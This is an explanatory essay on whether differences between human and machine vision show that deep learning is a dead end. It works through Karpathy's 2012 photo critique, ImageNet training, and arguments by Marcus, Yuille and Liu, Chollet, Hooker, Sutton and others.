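# Whether the gap between human and machine vision shows that deep learning is a dead end

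## The argument from human vision, step by step

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which engineers build neural networks with many layers and train them by adjusting their weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes, step by step to reduce error on data. It first became famous for image classification, which means assigning a picture one label from a fixed list, and today's chatbots also run on it. Many people feel that the way machines recognise images is nothing like human seeing. They conclude that deep learning is a dead end, meaning that it cannot lead to human-level intelligence however much anyone develops it, and that researchers will need a different approach. Human-level intelligence is the ability to do the range of cognitive tasks that people do, about as well as they do.

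### The president's foot on the scale

Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford and later a founding member of OpenAI, expressed the feeling behind this conclusion in a blog post about one photograph, *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, on 22 October 2012. Karpathy (2012) wrote that the picture was funny and made him sad about the outlook for his field.

White House photographer Pete Souza took the photograph in August 2010, in a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas. The president's trip director, Marvin Nicholson, had stopped to weigh himself, and Barack Obama was pressing a foot on the back of the scale. Souza wrote in his caption that "Everyone but Marvin was in on the joke" (Reading the Pictures, *Anticipating a Conversation with Pete Souza at Photoville*, 2017).

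Karpathy listed what a computer would need to do to understand the scene as a person does. It must notice three mirrors and discount the duplicate people in them. It must recognize Obama from a few pixels of face, helped by the suits around him. The scale is only a few white pixels that blend into the background, so the computer must find it from Nicholson's pose and from knowing what people do with scales. It must work out that Obama's foot is on top of the scale in three dimensions, not just near it in the flat image. It must know that a scale measures the force on it, so the extra foot makes the reading too high. It must also understand what the people perceive and feel. Nicholson cannot see behind himself and will hardly feel the push. People are touchy about their weight, so the number will confuse him in a few seconds, and the men in the background are laughing because they can see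 this coming. The prank is funnier because the president is playing it.

Very little of this is recognising objects. (Karpathy, incidentally, put everyone in a hallway. A person can get the whole joke and mislabel the room.)

Karpathy was pessimistic because he compared this list with what the field was working on. Researchers tested their best systems on assigning a label to a whole image or drawing boxes around objects, and he called the rest of the work "specific, disconnected, and only half works". He could not see how anyone would gather the data from which a program might learn how a scale works. He did not believe the argument that many more images, videos and texts, plus a better-tuned learning algorithm, would be enough. He thought that crucial pieces were missing, that getting the right training data in the right form would be a central problem, and that computers might need embodiment,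 meaning years of continuous experience and the ability to act on the world. On the index of his blog, he still summarizes the post as a depressing look at the field "For those who like to think that AI is anywhere close."

Karpathy wrote in his post that the field was very far from its goal and that he could not see how it would get there. His complaint was about computer vision in general, including its tasks and datasets. He did not single out neural networks or write that they could never reach the goal. *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) looks at progress in the twelve years after the post. Getting from the post's pessimism to a case against deep learning takes several more steps, which depend on what an image classifier is.

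### How a machine learns to label pictures

ImageNet, one of the two benchmarks that Karpathy named, is a collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), which Karpathy co-wrote, describes how its makers built it. They took concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and typed the words into image search engines in several languages. Then they paid online workers to look at each result and vote on whether it contained the object. Harder categories needed more votes, so five people might have to agree before an image was labelled "Burmese cat". By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts.

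The yearly competition that made the dataset famous used 1,000 of those categories, including 120 dog breeds. From 2012 its training set held 1,281,167 images, with 732 to 1,300 per category. Each image had one correct label, so the name of one object in Souza's photograph would count as a complete and correct description of it.

A convolutional network, the type of model that came to dominate the competition, takes in pixels and gives out a score for each category. The picture enters as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer holds small filters. Technica Curiosa's *Convolutional Neural Networks, Section 2* gives a typical size of 5 by 5 pixels by 3 colours, so 75 weights. The program slides each filter across the picture, and at every position it multiplies the 75 weights by the 75 numbers underneath and adds up the products. A large sum means that the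 patch resembles the filter's pattern, perhaps a diagonal edge. The next layer runs its own filters over the resulting maps, so it responds to combinations of the first layer's patterns. Engineers choose how many filters each layer has, but training finds the filters themselves, as Jordan explains in *Convolutional neural networks*. The network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) beat earlier methods with five convolutional layers and 60 million weights.

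Training begins with random weights. The program feeds in a labelled picture and converts the network's scores into probabilities that add up to one. It then computes a loss, a number for how wrong the output was, usually −ln(p), where p is the probability on the correct label. If the picture shows a whippet and the network puts 0.1 on "whippet", the loss is about 2.3. At 0.9 it is about 0.1. No formula gives the best weights outright, as lecture slides from the University of Pittsburgh point out, so the program works by repetition. For every weight it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and it moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

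new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

After many passes over the million pictures, the engineers freeze the weights and test the network on new pictures. Nothing in the procedure favours the cues that people use, so the network can learn any regularity in the pixels that lowers the loss.

### The argument in numbered steps

Visual recognition means working out what is in a scene. It includes classification, but also identifying parts, positions, counts and relations. The inference from human vision runs as follows.

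1. People and machines differ in visual recognition.
2. The difference comes from the method, and not from too little data, too small a network or too little training.
3. What the method lacks in vision is needed for intelligence in general.
4. Therefore the method is a dead end.

If the three premises hold, the conclusion follows. Hardly anyone disputes that people and machines differ. The claim about the cause is much harder to establish, because a single failure usually has several possible causes.

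*Deep Nets* (Yuille and Liu, 2018), by two vision researchers at Johns Hopkins University, describes a test in which researchers placed a sofa in a computer-generated scene and moved the camera around it. They scored a standard object detector by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses the sofa or raises false alarms. From one bearing, the score was 1.0 with the camera 30 degrees up but 0.1 at 60 degrees. A person would recognise the sofa from both angles. The detector's failure may not reflect a deep difference from human vision, though, because Yuille and Liu suggest that the training pictures may have favoured certain viewpoints. If so, more varied pictures would fix the fault without a change of method. To show that the method is at fault, someone has to show that a failure persists as data, size and training improve, or give a reason why it must.

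If intelligence in general needs the missing ingredient, that ingredient cannot be sight, because people blind from birth learn, reason and hold jobs. It must be something that both sight and other kinds of thinking depend on, such as an understanding of how objects push on each other or of what another person can know. This reading is appealing because many of the items on Karpathy's list are about physics and other minds. It also means that pictures are only one place to look for the ingredient, and a machine might show it, or lack it, in other tasks.

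### Three things people call the gap

"The recognition gap" can mean any measured difference between people and machines on visual tasks. People use the phrase for at least three differences, which don't always occur together.

The gap may mean lower accuracy. For example, someone without their glasses misreads a departure board that the person next to them reads easily. Both read the same way and have decades of practice, and they differ only in accuracy.

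The gap between human and machine vision may be a difference in the errors they make or in the mechanism behind their answers. Two cashiers might each catch 95 out of 100 forged banknotes but miss different ones, because one feels the paper and the other checks the watermark. Yuille and Liu mention an early dataset in which fish were easy to detect because only fish had water behind them. A program could score well on it by detecting only the water. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. Differences like these can remain even when a program is more accurate than people overall. An article in Communications of the ACM predicts that computers will surpass people at naming dog breeds and the model years of cars, and notes that people instantly recognise Obama with his face turned away from the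 camera.

The gap may instead be one of experience. A machine may need more examples than a person to reach the same skill, just as one learner driver may need 60 lessons to drive as well as another does after 20. Children learn to recognise dogs without being shown 732 labelled whippets. In a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy why AI should not aim to learn as people and animals do, rapidly and without labels. *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (ishankhire, 2026) reports Karpathy's reply that animals came out of a very different optimisation process. A zebra walks as soon as it is born, so evolution must have found some way to store the skill in DNA. The size of the experience gap therefore depends on whether one starts counting at birth or some hundreds of millions of years earlier. Either way, an engineer who needs a machine to learn a new job from a handful of examples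 still has a problem.

In the same conversation, which Willison (2025) quotes at length, Karpathy called language models "a different kind of intelligence", closer to ghosts than to animals because they learn by imitating what people have put on the internet. He thought engineers should make them somewhat more animal-like over time, but he did not regard the difference itself as a defect.

The argument often goes wrong by switching between these meanings. Someone sees a machine make a bizarre mistake, which is evidence of a different mechanism, and concludes, without separate evidence, that the machine is less able overall or could never learn from less data.

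### Local optima, in weights and in research

"Local optimum" is a milder term than "dead end". It means a point where every small change makes things worse, although a better point exists elsewhere. A walker in thick fog who looks for the highest ground by always stepping uphill will stop where every step leads down. That spot may be the summit of the range or only a foothill, and the walker can't tell which from the slope underfoot.

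"Local minimum" also has a technical meaning in deep learning, which is easy to confuse with the one at issue here. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, and it might in principle get stuck at a poor local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss but a very different set of weights would. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that under certain simplifying assumptions every local minimum of a deep network's expected loss is a global one, so there are no poor minima to get stuck in. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) constructs datasets on which a strongly suboptimal minimum does exist, but acknowledges that training seldom seems to suffer from bad minima in practice.

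None of this bears on whether deep learning is a local optimum as a research approach. In research, progress comes through papers and product releases and is judged by performance on whatever the field measures. A rival approach performs worse at first because nobody has spent ten years tuning it, and students and reviewers drift towards what already works. Yuille and Liu write that it sometimes seems hard to publish anything unrelated to neural networks, and that courses neglect older techniques. But some researchers can work on a rival approach while it still performs worse, as the rest keep improving the dominant one. This happened with neural networks, which fell out of fashion after the 1990s, when other methods did better, but a few researchers kept working on them.

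The claim about the field is also stronger than it sounds, because it requires that no modest change to current practice, whether in data, training goal, size or architecture, still improves results. Even if that were true, researchers willing to try a very different approach could still use many of their existing tools.

### Which method, and who denies what

In the numbered argument, "the method" could mean an image classifier, a large language model or deep learning as a whole. An ImageNet-style classifier can only output one of 1,000 labels, so it is obviously a dead end as a route to human-level intelligence. A large language model is a deep network trained to predict text. Many are now multimodal, which means they take images as well as text and answer in text. *The Dawn of LMMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes these multimodal models as language models extended with "multi-sensory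 skills". Deep learning as a whole also includes networks that learn from video or from a robot's movements, and a proof that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence would not apply to those networks. Likewise, the performance of a sofa detector from the 2010s is weak evidence about a multimodal model trained on different data for a different goal.

Yuille and Liu, who call deep learning a local optimum, come nearest to accepting the whole argument. They judge deep networks much less flexible and general-purpose than human vision, and they suspect that natural images may be too varied for methods of this type. They think deep networks "in their current form" are unlikely to be the best long-term route to general-purpose intelligent machines. So they accept the premise about the cause, at least for the networks of 2018. They don't accept the strict form of the conclusion, because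 they expect many aspects of deep networks to remain. They also complain that people often confidently tell them deep networks can never do things that they already know the networks can do.

Others deny the premise about the cause. They accept that image classifiers differ from people, but attribute the difference to a narrow task and limited data. They hold that deep learning has already spread far beyond image classification, and their main evidence is the success of language models, which use the same basic training procedure on a much broader task. One of the attitudes to language models listed in Barron's (2023) slides for a computer-vision workshop is that even someone with no interest in AI should count them as "very strong evidence for scaling maximalism", the belief that larger networks and more data will keep bringing gains. People who hold this view can also doubt that general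 intelligence needs whatever the classifiers lack.

Another camp wants different training data and goals. Its members accept that machines see differently and that what is missing matters for intelligence in general. But they blame labelled photographs and text rather than deep learning, and they would keep the many-layered networks and the step-by-step adjustment of weights. Some would also blame language models. Karpathy leaned this way in his 2012 remarks about embodiment and the right training data. So does the researcher Vincent Sitzmann, who expects models that go directly from perception to action to absorb what remains of computer vision. Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) disputes his premise that vision is only for action.

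## The case that deep learning is a local optimum

People who call deep learning a local optimum usually grant that it works and keeps improving. They object to the inference that it will therefore reach human-level vision.

### Early success and the last step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked that inference for decades. He called it the first-step fallacy, a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had noticed that AI optimists of the 1960s treated a successful first step as if it ensured eventual success. Dreyfus compared them to someone who climbs a hill and concludes from the height gained that they can reach the sky.

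The argument is that early success shows only that a method can handle the early problems, and that the later problems may be of a different kind. Both premises are hard to deny, but the second is only about a possibility. The argument can therefore remove a reason for confidence in a method, but it can't show that the method will fail. That would require identifying the later problems and explaining why the method can't handle them.

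Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI of the 1960s, in which programmers wrote down facts and rules by hand, was a dead end. He thought that human skill does not consist of rules, so no list of rules would be enough. This argument doesn't apply to deep learning, where nobody writes the rules. In an essay on the history of the field, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart put neural networks in a separate school from the rule-writers, closer to neuroscience than to rationalist philosophy.

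Dreyfus's specific predictions were also riskier than the general warning. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of his claim that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong, and robots now play table tennis. The general warning also weakens as successes accumulate. One success doesn't show whether the next problem is of the same kind, but after speech recognition, translation and Go, someone who expects the next problem to be different needs to explain why.

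### More pictures than anyone can collect

Yuille and Liu's explanation starts with the number of possible images. Photographing a mug in every combination of 10 angles, 10 kinds of light and 10 backgrounds takes 1,000 pictures. If other objects partly block the mug, and each of nine patches can be visible or hidden, there are 2⁹ = 512 patterns, or 511 without the one that hides it completely. That makes 511,000 pictures. Adding a second object with as many possible appearances raises the total to about 261 billion.

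Yuille and Liu consider a graphics program that draws a single object and has 13 settings, such as camera position, lighting and texture. If each setting has 1,000 possible values, the program can draw 1,000¹³ = 10³⁹ different images. At 30 images a second, a person sees roughly 10⁹ a year and would need 10³⁰ years to see them all.

The usual way of training and testing a network assumes that the pictures are a random sample, large enough to represent the world. If the number of possible scenes grows this fast, no sample is large enough, and the network will keep meeting combinations it has never seen. In one example, researchers pasted a guitar into a picture of a monkey in the jungle. The network mistook the monkey for a person and the guitar for a bird, presumably because people carry guitars and birds live in jungles. Some rare combinations matter a great deal, such as a baby sitting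 in the road, which datasets for self-driving cars almost never contain.

But people manage without having seen 10³⁹ images, so the count alone can't show that a finite sample is too small. A learner that works out the effect of each factor separately, such as angle or light, has 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 things to learn about the mug instead of 1,000. For the graphics program it would be 13,000 instead of 10³⁹. Yuille and Liu call this factorizing, and the whole argument depends on whether deep networks can do it. They write that this is an open issue, but they suspect that networks mostly can't, because they picture a network as a dictionary of templates that can hold an enormous variety of image patterns and fill in between them but can't go far beyond them.

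Yuille and Liu prefer compositional models, which describe a scene as parts put together by a grammar. To read a letter behind some bars, such a model first generates candidate letters from the visible fragments and then checks each one against the whole picture. A missing leg doesn't count against an R if a bar covers where the leg should be. Yuille and Liu report that a model of this type did well on CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters websites use to block bots, and that deep networks did much worse. They admit that the parts and the grammar are hard to learn. They also exempt tasks with little variety from their criticism of deep networks, such as reading medical scans, where the pancreas is always close to the duodenum.

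In 2018 they were disappointed by the pictures that neural networks could generate. Stable Diffusion, a deep network released four years later, can draw a monkey with a guitar in a jungle from a written description. A network that had only stored templates of whole scenes couldn't do that, so networks can factorize to some extent. But drawing a scene is a different task from recognising one, and nobody has shown that the ability extends to every combination that a self-driving car might encounter. The counting argument is still a good reason to distrust a high score on a fixed set of test pictures, but it is a weaker reason to expect that networks will stop improving.

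### Marcus's list, then and now

The psychologist Gary Marcus has made the broadest case. In *Deep Learning* (2018) he wrote that his largest fear was of a field "trapped in a local minimum", exploring one class of accessible but limited models and neglecting riskier ideas. (Minimum and optimum mean the same thing here. It depends on whether one counts errors or successes.)

He traces many of his complaints to an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to copy a number, so that the right output for 12 was 12. The numbers were in binary, with one input and one output per digit, and the training examples were all even. The trained networks copied even numbers correctly, including some new ones, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, a network returned 14. Adding units or layers made no difference.

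This happens because every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the correct last digit was always 0 during training. A network that always outputs 0 in that position makes no errors there, so training does not change this behavior. Marcus concludes that networks can generalize between their training examples but not outside what he calls the training space.

However, the examples fit the rule "copy the number" and the rule "copy every digit but the last, and make that 0" equally well. People choose the first because they already expect rules like "copy". So the experiment shows that a learner needs the right expectations, but not where they must come from. Engineers can build some of them in. Marcus himself points out that convolution, which slides one filter across the whole picture, guarantees that a network treats an object the same way wherever it appears. A network might also learn expectations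 from much broader training.

*Deep Learning* lists ten limits of the field, and *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) likens the list to Dreyfus's survey of an earlier generation of AI. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) gives a shorter list of six that retains most of the earlier complaints.

| Limit in 2018 | In Belle and Marcus |
|---|---|
| Needs very large amounts of data | Still listed |
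| Learns shallowly and transfers little to new situations | Not a separate item |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchy, such as a clause within a clause | Still listed, under structured reasoning |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Not a separate item |
| Is not transparent | Still listed |
| Combines poorly with prior knowledge | Still listed |
| Cannot inherently tell causation from correlation | Still listed, under structured reasoning |
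| Presumes a largely stable world | Still listed, as trouble in environments unlike the training data |
| Gives answers that people cannot fully trust | Listed as a lack of guarantees |
| Is hard to engineer with | Not a separate item |

The tone has hardened since 2018, when nearly every item contained the words "thus far", and the limits are now described as "perhaps fundamentally irreparable". Yet all the works that Belle and Marcus cite for the six items date from 2022 or earlier, including one from 1998, though they discuss newer studies of language models later. Older evidence is enough for the complaints about opacity and missing guarantees, since nobody claims to have fixed either, but complaints about what networks can't do go out of date quickly.

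Current chatbots can handle several of the examples Marcus gave in 2018. He asked whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. He thought such questions called for entirely different tools alongside deep learning. He also defined a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, and noted that people can use the word at once, while deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition. Chatbots can now answer questions about who has a schmister when the prompt includes the definition.

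In March 2022 Marcus published an essay called "Deep learning is hitting a wall", which he defended in Fortune (2025). He later conceded that he had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool that searches the web and writes reports, might work. He thought he had been right about most other things, including continued trouble with reasoning and invented facts. But despite their trouble with reasoning, AI systems now have some remarkable successes. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had worked for several weeks on an open problem when he learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it. Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

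Marcus wants to keep deep learning but combine it with symbolic AI, the tradition of explicit rules and logic. The combination is usually called neurosymbolic AI. He called deep learning a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches. In 2026 he announced that his side had won. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he cites the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. At its centre he found 3,167 lines of ordinary code with 486 branch points, which he regards as classical symbolic AI. He concludes that the product is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

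A reader of Marcus's newsletter agreed that the ordinary code around the language model explains the improvement, but denied that this makes the system neurosymbolic and called Marcus's claim of victory unearned. The disagreement is partly about what "neurosymbolic" means. The leak shows that the code exists, but not how much it contributes. Finding out would require running the same code with an older, weaker language model and seeing how much of the performance remains.

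If Marcus is right about Claude Code, deep learning looks less like a local optimum. On his account, adding a few thousand lines of ordinary code around a neural network brought a large gain, so a small change would have improved results without making them worse first.

### Skill, and learning new skills

François Chollet, who wrote the widely used neural network library Keras, makes a point close to Marcus's about the training space. He argues that a deep network fits a smooth curve to its examples, so it does well on new cases that fall between old ones and badly on cases further out. In December 2017 he wrote that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory", a remark Marcus quotes at the head of his paper.

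"Between" is hard to define. A photograph consists of many thousands of numbers, and hardly any new photograph lies between old ones in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. So the claim has to be about what the network extracts from the pixels, where it is much harder to check. The range of the examples also matters. If they include a large share of what people have written, a great deal of useful work may lie between them.

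Chollet's second argument doesn't depend on this. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a learner acquires new skills rather than by the skills it already has. Two people may speak equally good Portuguese, one after thirty years in Lisbon and the other after six months with a textbook. You couldn't tell from a test of their Portuguese which of them would learn Finnish faster. Similarly, a developer with enough data can get a high score on almost any fixed task, but the score won't show how the system would do on a task for which no data exist. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills.

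The distinction between having a skill and learning it efficiently is sound, and it means that test scores alone don't establish intelligence. But it is an incomplete argument that deep learning is a dead end. Someone who takes thirty years to learn Portuguese can still speak it. When a task changes little, a slow learner needs more time and examples but can still learn to do it. Slow learning limits what a system can do when the task is new and examples are few, as in some of the work people do.

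In 2017, Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued that people can learn from so few examples because they build concepts out of parts, model what causes what, and use earlier learning to speed up later learning. Someone who sees one character from an unfamiliar alphabet can usually write another, because they see the strokes and guess how a hand made them. A network that learns only which pixels go with which label learns neither the strokes nor how they were made.

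MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) describes related work by Eyal Dechter, a student of Tenenbaum's. Dechter observed that people learn to make a soufflé in steps such as "whip the egg whites", rather than one elbow movement at a time. These steps contain smaller ones, such as "crack the eggs", and cooks reuse them in other recipes. He built a procedure that explores a new field, saves the useful pieces and explores again with them. According to the article, a deep network might need 40 million pictures to recognise a hot dog, while Dechter's two-year-old daughter needs to see one hot dog.

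That comparison counts all of the network's training but only the last step of Susannah's. She had already seen up to two billion images, by Yuille and Liu's figure of 10⁹ a year, though most were unlabelled, which is a real difference. Yuille and Liu also report that a network that has already learned many categories can learn a new one from a few examples. They suggest that children may do something similar, learning slowly until they have enough building blocks and quickly after that. The argument from Lake and his co-authors is best read as a list of what to look for in any system, including a neural network. They did not claim that neural networks could never acquire the three ingredients.

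### Hinton's doubts about his own method

In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues showed that backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much each weight contributed to an error, could train networks with many layers. He had more reason than most to defend deep learning, but in September 2017 he said of backpropagation, "My view is throw it all away and start again." Other scientists at the same conference replied that backpropagation still had a core role in AI's future, according to an Axios report carried in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017).

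Hinton disliked its dependence on labelled data, according to Marcus. He also worried about changes in viewpoint, because convolution can handle an object that moves across the picture but not one that turns or tilts. Hinton and his co-authors wrote that handling those changes required exponential growth in either the grid of detectors or the labelled training set, which is the same explosion Yuille and Liu described. In response, Hinton proposed capsule networks, which group artificial neurons into units that represent an object's position and orientation.

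The worry about labels has since weakened considerably. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, so the text itself provides the right answer. Researchers changed the training goal but kept backpropagation. Hinton also changed his mind. When he left Google in 2023, he told interviewers that backpropagation might be a better way to learn than whatever the brain does.

### How a field gets stuck

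A field can also get stuck because of how its members choose what to work on. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Her main example of a loser is deep learning itself. Researchers had invented backpropagation by the 1960s and reinvented it twice by 1988, and by 1989 they had combined it with convolutional networks. But ordinary processors work through instructions one after another, while a deep network needs huge numbers of simple multiplications at the same time. The popular programming languages for AI, LISP and Prolog, suited logic. A 1969 book by Papert and Marvin Minsky also proved that networks with only two layers could do very little, and most researchers then gave up on neural networks, according to MIT Technology Review. Many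 people had in effect declared deep learning a dead end before anyone had the equipment to try it.

Manufacturers had designed graphics chips for video games, and the chips could do many simple calculations in parallel. In the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on them. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

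Hooker thinks deep learning's luck may now be holding back other ideas. A new generation of chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for calculations they know customers will want. Capsule networks, for example, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that chips built for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, could lock the field into that design. That would hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining all of it over several rounds.

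Researchers can respond by writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, as *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends. This also gives manufacturers a market to build for. Capsule networks and text diffusion models are themselves deep networks, so they show how a field can get stuck on one kind of deep learning, but they are weaker evidence that it is stuck on deep learning as a whole.

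Money and talent also flow toward deep learning. When Toronto's Vector Institute for AI was starting up in 2017, two of its founders surveyed local companies and found demand for ten times as many AI experts as Canada produced each year. Those jobs give students little reason to do a doctorate on something else. Tsimenidis (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, worries that researchers prefer finding new applications to fixing weaknesses. Scientific American reports that many researchers welcome neurosymbolic work as an escape from an "unhealthy monopoly" of neural networks.

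On this view, benchmarks also discourage researchers from looking beyond current methods. Marcus complains of a contest culture in which every problem comes with neatly packaged data, while "life is not a Kaggle competition" (Kaggle is a website that hosts such contests). Yuille and Liu add that researchers drift towards tasks that are easy to label. Drawing a box around a person is much quicker than marking every joint, so boxes get more attention. Hinton said in 2017 that most conferences consisted of "making minor variations" instead of asking what was deficient in current methods.

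These pressures would also exist if deep learning were the best method, because companies would still pay for it and students would still study it in large numbers. The pressures explain how researchers could stay at a local optimum, but they aren't evidence that deep learning is one.

### Telling a local optimum from a slow climb

The case that deep learning is a local optimum would be strong if it stopped improving as developers added data and computing power, and a rival approach then overtook it. Either observation alone would be ambiguous.

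Slow progress can look like a halt. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power removes a tenth of the remaining errors. An error rate of 20% falls to 18%, then 16.2%, then 14.6%. Each gain is smaller than the last and takes ten times as much computing power, so on an ordinary chart the curve appears to flatten out, even though the error rate would keep falling towards zero. Hooker mentions two versions of an image classifier. The first had 21.8 million weights and reached 78.8% accuracy on ImageNet, and the next had 41.1 million and reached 80%. That is a small gain for nearly twice as many weights, but both versions used the same labelled photographs, so the comparison doesn't show what more or different data would do.

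It also matters what the curve measures. OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws paper found that models improved regularly with more data, more computing power and larger size, and some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. Marcus objected that the measures that improved were not the ones that mattered. He could be right even if the curve shows no plateau, and then the argument has to be about tasks that people care about.

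A rival to deep learning would have to outperform it on a wide range of tasks, or at least improve faster as its resources grow. Winning at one task is not enough. A pocket calculator beats many language models at long multiplication, but nobody thinks calculators are the way to human-level intelligence. Deep networks displaced the older methods of computer vision by meeting this standard. Yuille and Liu recall that vision researchers were fairly sceptical of deep networks until the ImageNet result of 2012. Soon afterwards, deep networks also overtook the best existing method for detecting objects, which modelled each object as a set of parts that could shift relative to one another.

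Hooker's history makes this half of the test hard to apply fairly. If anyone had run it in 1995, neural networks would have lost because they lacked the right chips. So the fact that no rival is winning now is only weak evidence that no better approach exists. A fairer trial would give both approaches the same modest budget, then a larger one, on hardware that suits each, and compare how fast they improve. Such a trial would be expensive, and hardly anyone has a reason to pay for it.

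So far no rival has overtaken deep learning in this sense. The successes that Belle and Marcus cite for their side include AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that proves geometry theorems. A language model suggests steps, and a symbolic program works out what follows from them. This may well show that a combination beats a neural network alone, but it doesn't show that the neural network is unnecessary.

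*For the Record* (2023), an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, makes two forecasts to be checked later but gives no argument for them. The weak forecast is that deep learning, including future designs of the same general kind, will not be sufficient for superintelligence. The strong forecast is that the first superintelligence will not contain any deep learning, so even a few convolutional layers for handling images would refute it. Neither Marcus nor Yuille and Liu go that far, since they expect to keep deep networks as a component.

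One commenter gave the strong forecast less than a 15% chance and said that 95% confidence in it would be "really wild". Others objected to the author's threshold for superintelligence, which is the ability to enclose a star to collect its energy or launch ships between galaxies. They thought that machines able to take over human research would matter much sooner. Both forecasts could therefore come true even if deep learning reached human-level intelligence.

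## The case that deep learning has moved far beyond classification

After ImageNet, engineers took the method that had labelled photographs and used it to write programs, prove theorems and operate computers. People who expect deep learning to go much further therefore argue that the faults of image classifiers do not limit what it can do.

### A general learner

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Jacob Cannell found support for this in the brain. He argues that a baby inherits the machinery for learning, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and learns almost everything else. Many evolutionary psychologists hold nearly the opposite view. They describe the mind as a collection of specialised programs, such as one for recognising faces and another for finding food, with most of the content inherited.

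Cannell's best evidence is an experiment from 2000, in which researchers rerouted the nerve paths from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Some blind people navigate by making clicks and listening to the echoes, which they process largely in "visual" cortex. Cannell adds that genes can't hold a detailed plan of the brain. They could encode every connection among 1,000 neurons, but the first visual area of the human brain alone has 200 million.

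Cannell defines a universal learning machine as one with an initial preference among possible programs, a function that scores outcomes, and a procedure that keeps rewriting its internal program to score higher. He thought deep learning's success in vision, speech and Atari games showed that simple designs with general learning were a path, "and perhaps the only viable path", to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

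The ferret experiments show that one patch of cortex can take over another's job, but not that an artificial neural network is equally versatile or can learn from as little experience. Cannell claims that such a machine can learn anything "given appropriate resources", but a 1990s PC can also run any program, given enough time and memory. The machine he describes also keeps learning for as long as it runs, whereas developers normally freeze a language model's weights before releasing it.

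In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, described a pattern in the history of AI. Researchers keep building their own knowledge into their programs, which helps at first, but general methods that make better use of growing computing power later outperform those programs. His examples include chess, where massive search beat programs full of human strategy, and vision, where convolutional networks outperformed hand-designed features.

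Sutton has serious doubts about language models, though many people cite his essay in support of them. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models learn to imitate people but don't learn from the results of their own actions. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If he is right, text written by people is another form of built-in human knowledge, and language models could be the next example of the essay's lesson. Sutton also co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Nature* which found that standard deep networks gradually lose the ability to learn when researchers train them on one task after another. Resetting a few little-used units along the way kept them learning. Because this repairs deep learning rather than replacing it, Sutton's position is closer to the camp that wants different training data and goals than to Marcus's.

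### One tool, or most of thought

The blogger Scott Alexander contrasted two views of how far image recognition had brought the field in *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?* (2016), a post he labelled as uninformed speculation. An engineer would say that classification is one tool among many. A program that recognises dogs has no goals involving them, and the part that sets goals and plans would need a new design, probably closer to ordinary programming. A biologist would say that the whole brain runs on similar cells doing similar things, and that the frontal lobe, which people use for planning, probably evolved from areas that handled perception in fish. If so, someone who has built a good imitation of visual cortex may need only modest changes to get the rest.

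Alexander found the biologist's answer more persuasive, partly because mistakes in seeing resemble mistakes in thinking. A grey figure looks white on a dark background, just as a mediocre option looks good next to worse ones. People miss the repeated "the" in "Paris in the the springtime" because they see what they expect, and he thinks the same process produces confirmation bias.

Ten years later, the biologist's view has held up better than the engineer's. The systems that plan and act today are deep networks, and nobody had to design a separate module to give them goals. The engineer was partly right, though, because products such as Claude Code surround the network with ordinary code. Engineers also took a route the biologist would not have expected, reaching general-purpose systems mainly through text and often adding pictures afterwards.

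### What carried over and what engineers added

A language model is still formally a classifier. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It may have 100,000 labels instead of 1,000, but the loss is the same −ln(p), and training lowers it in the same way.

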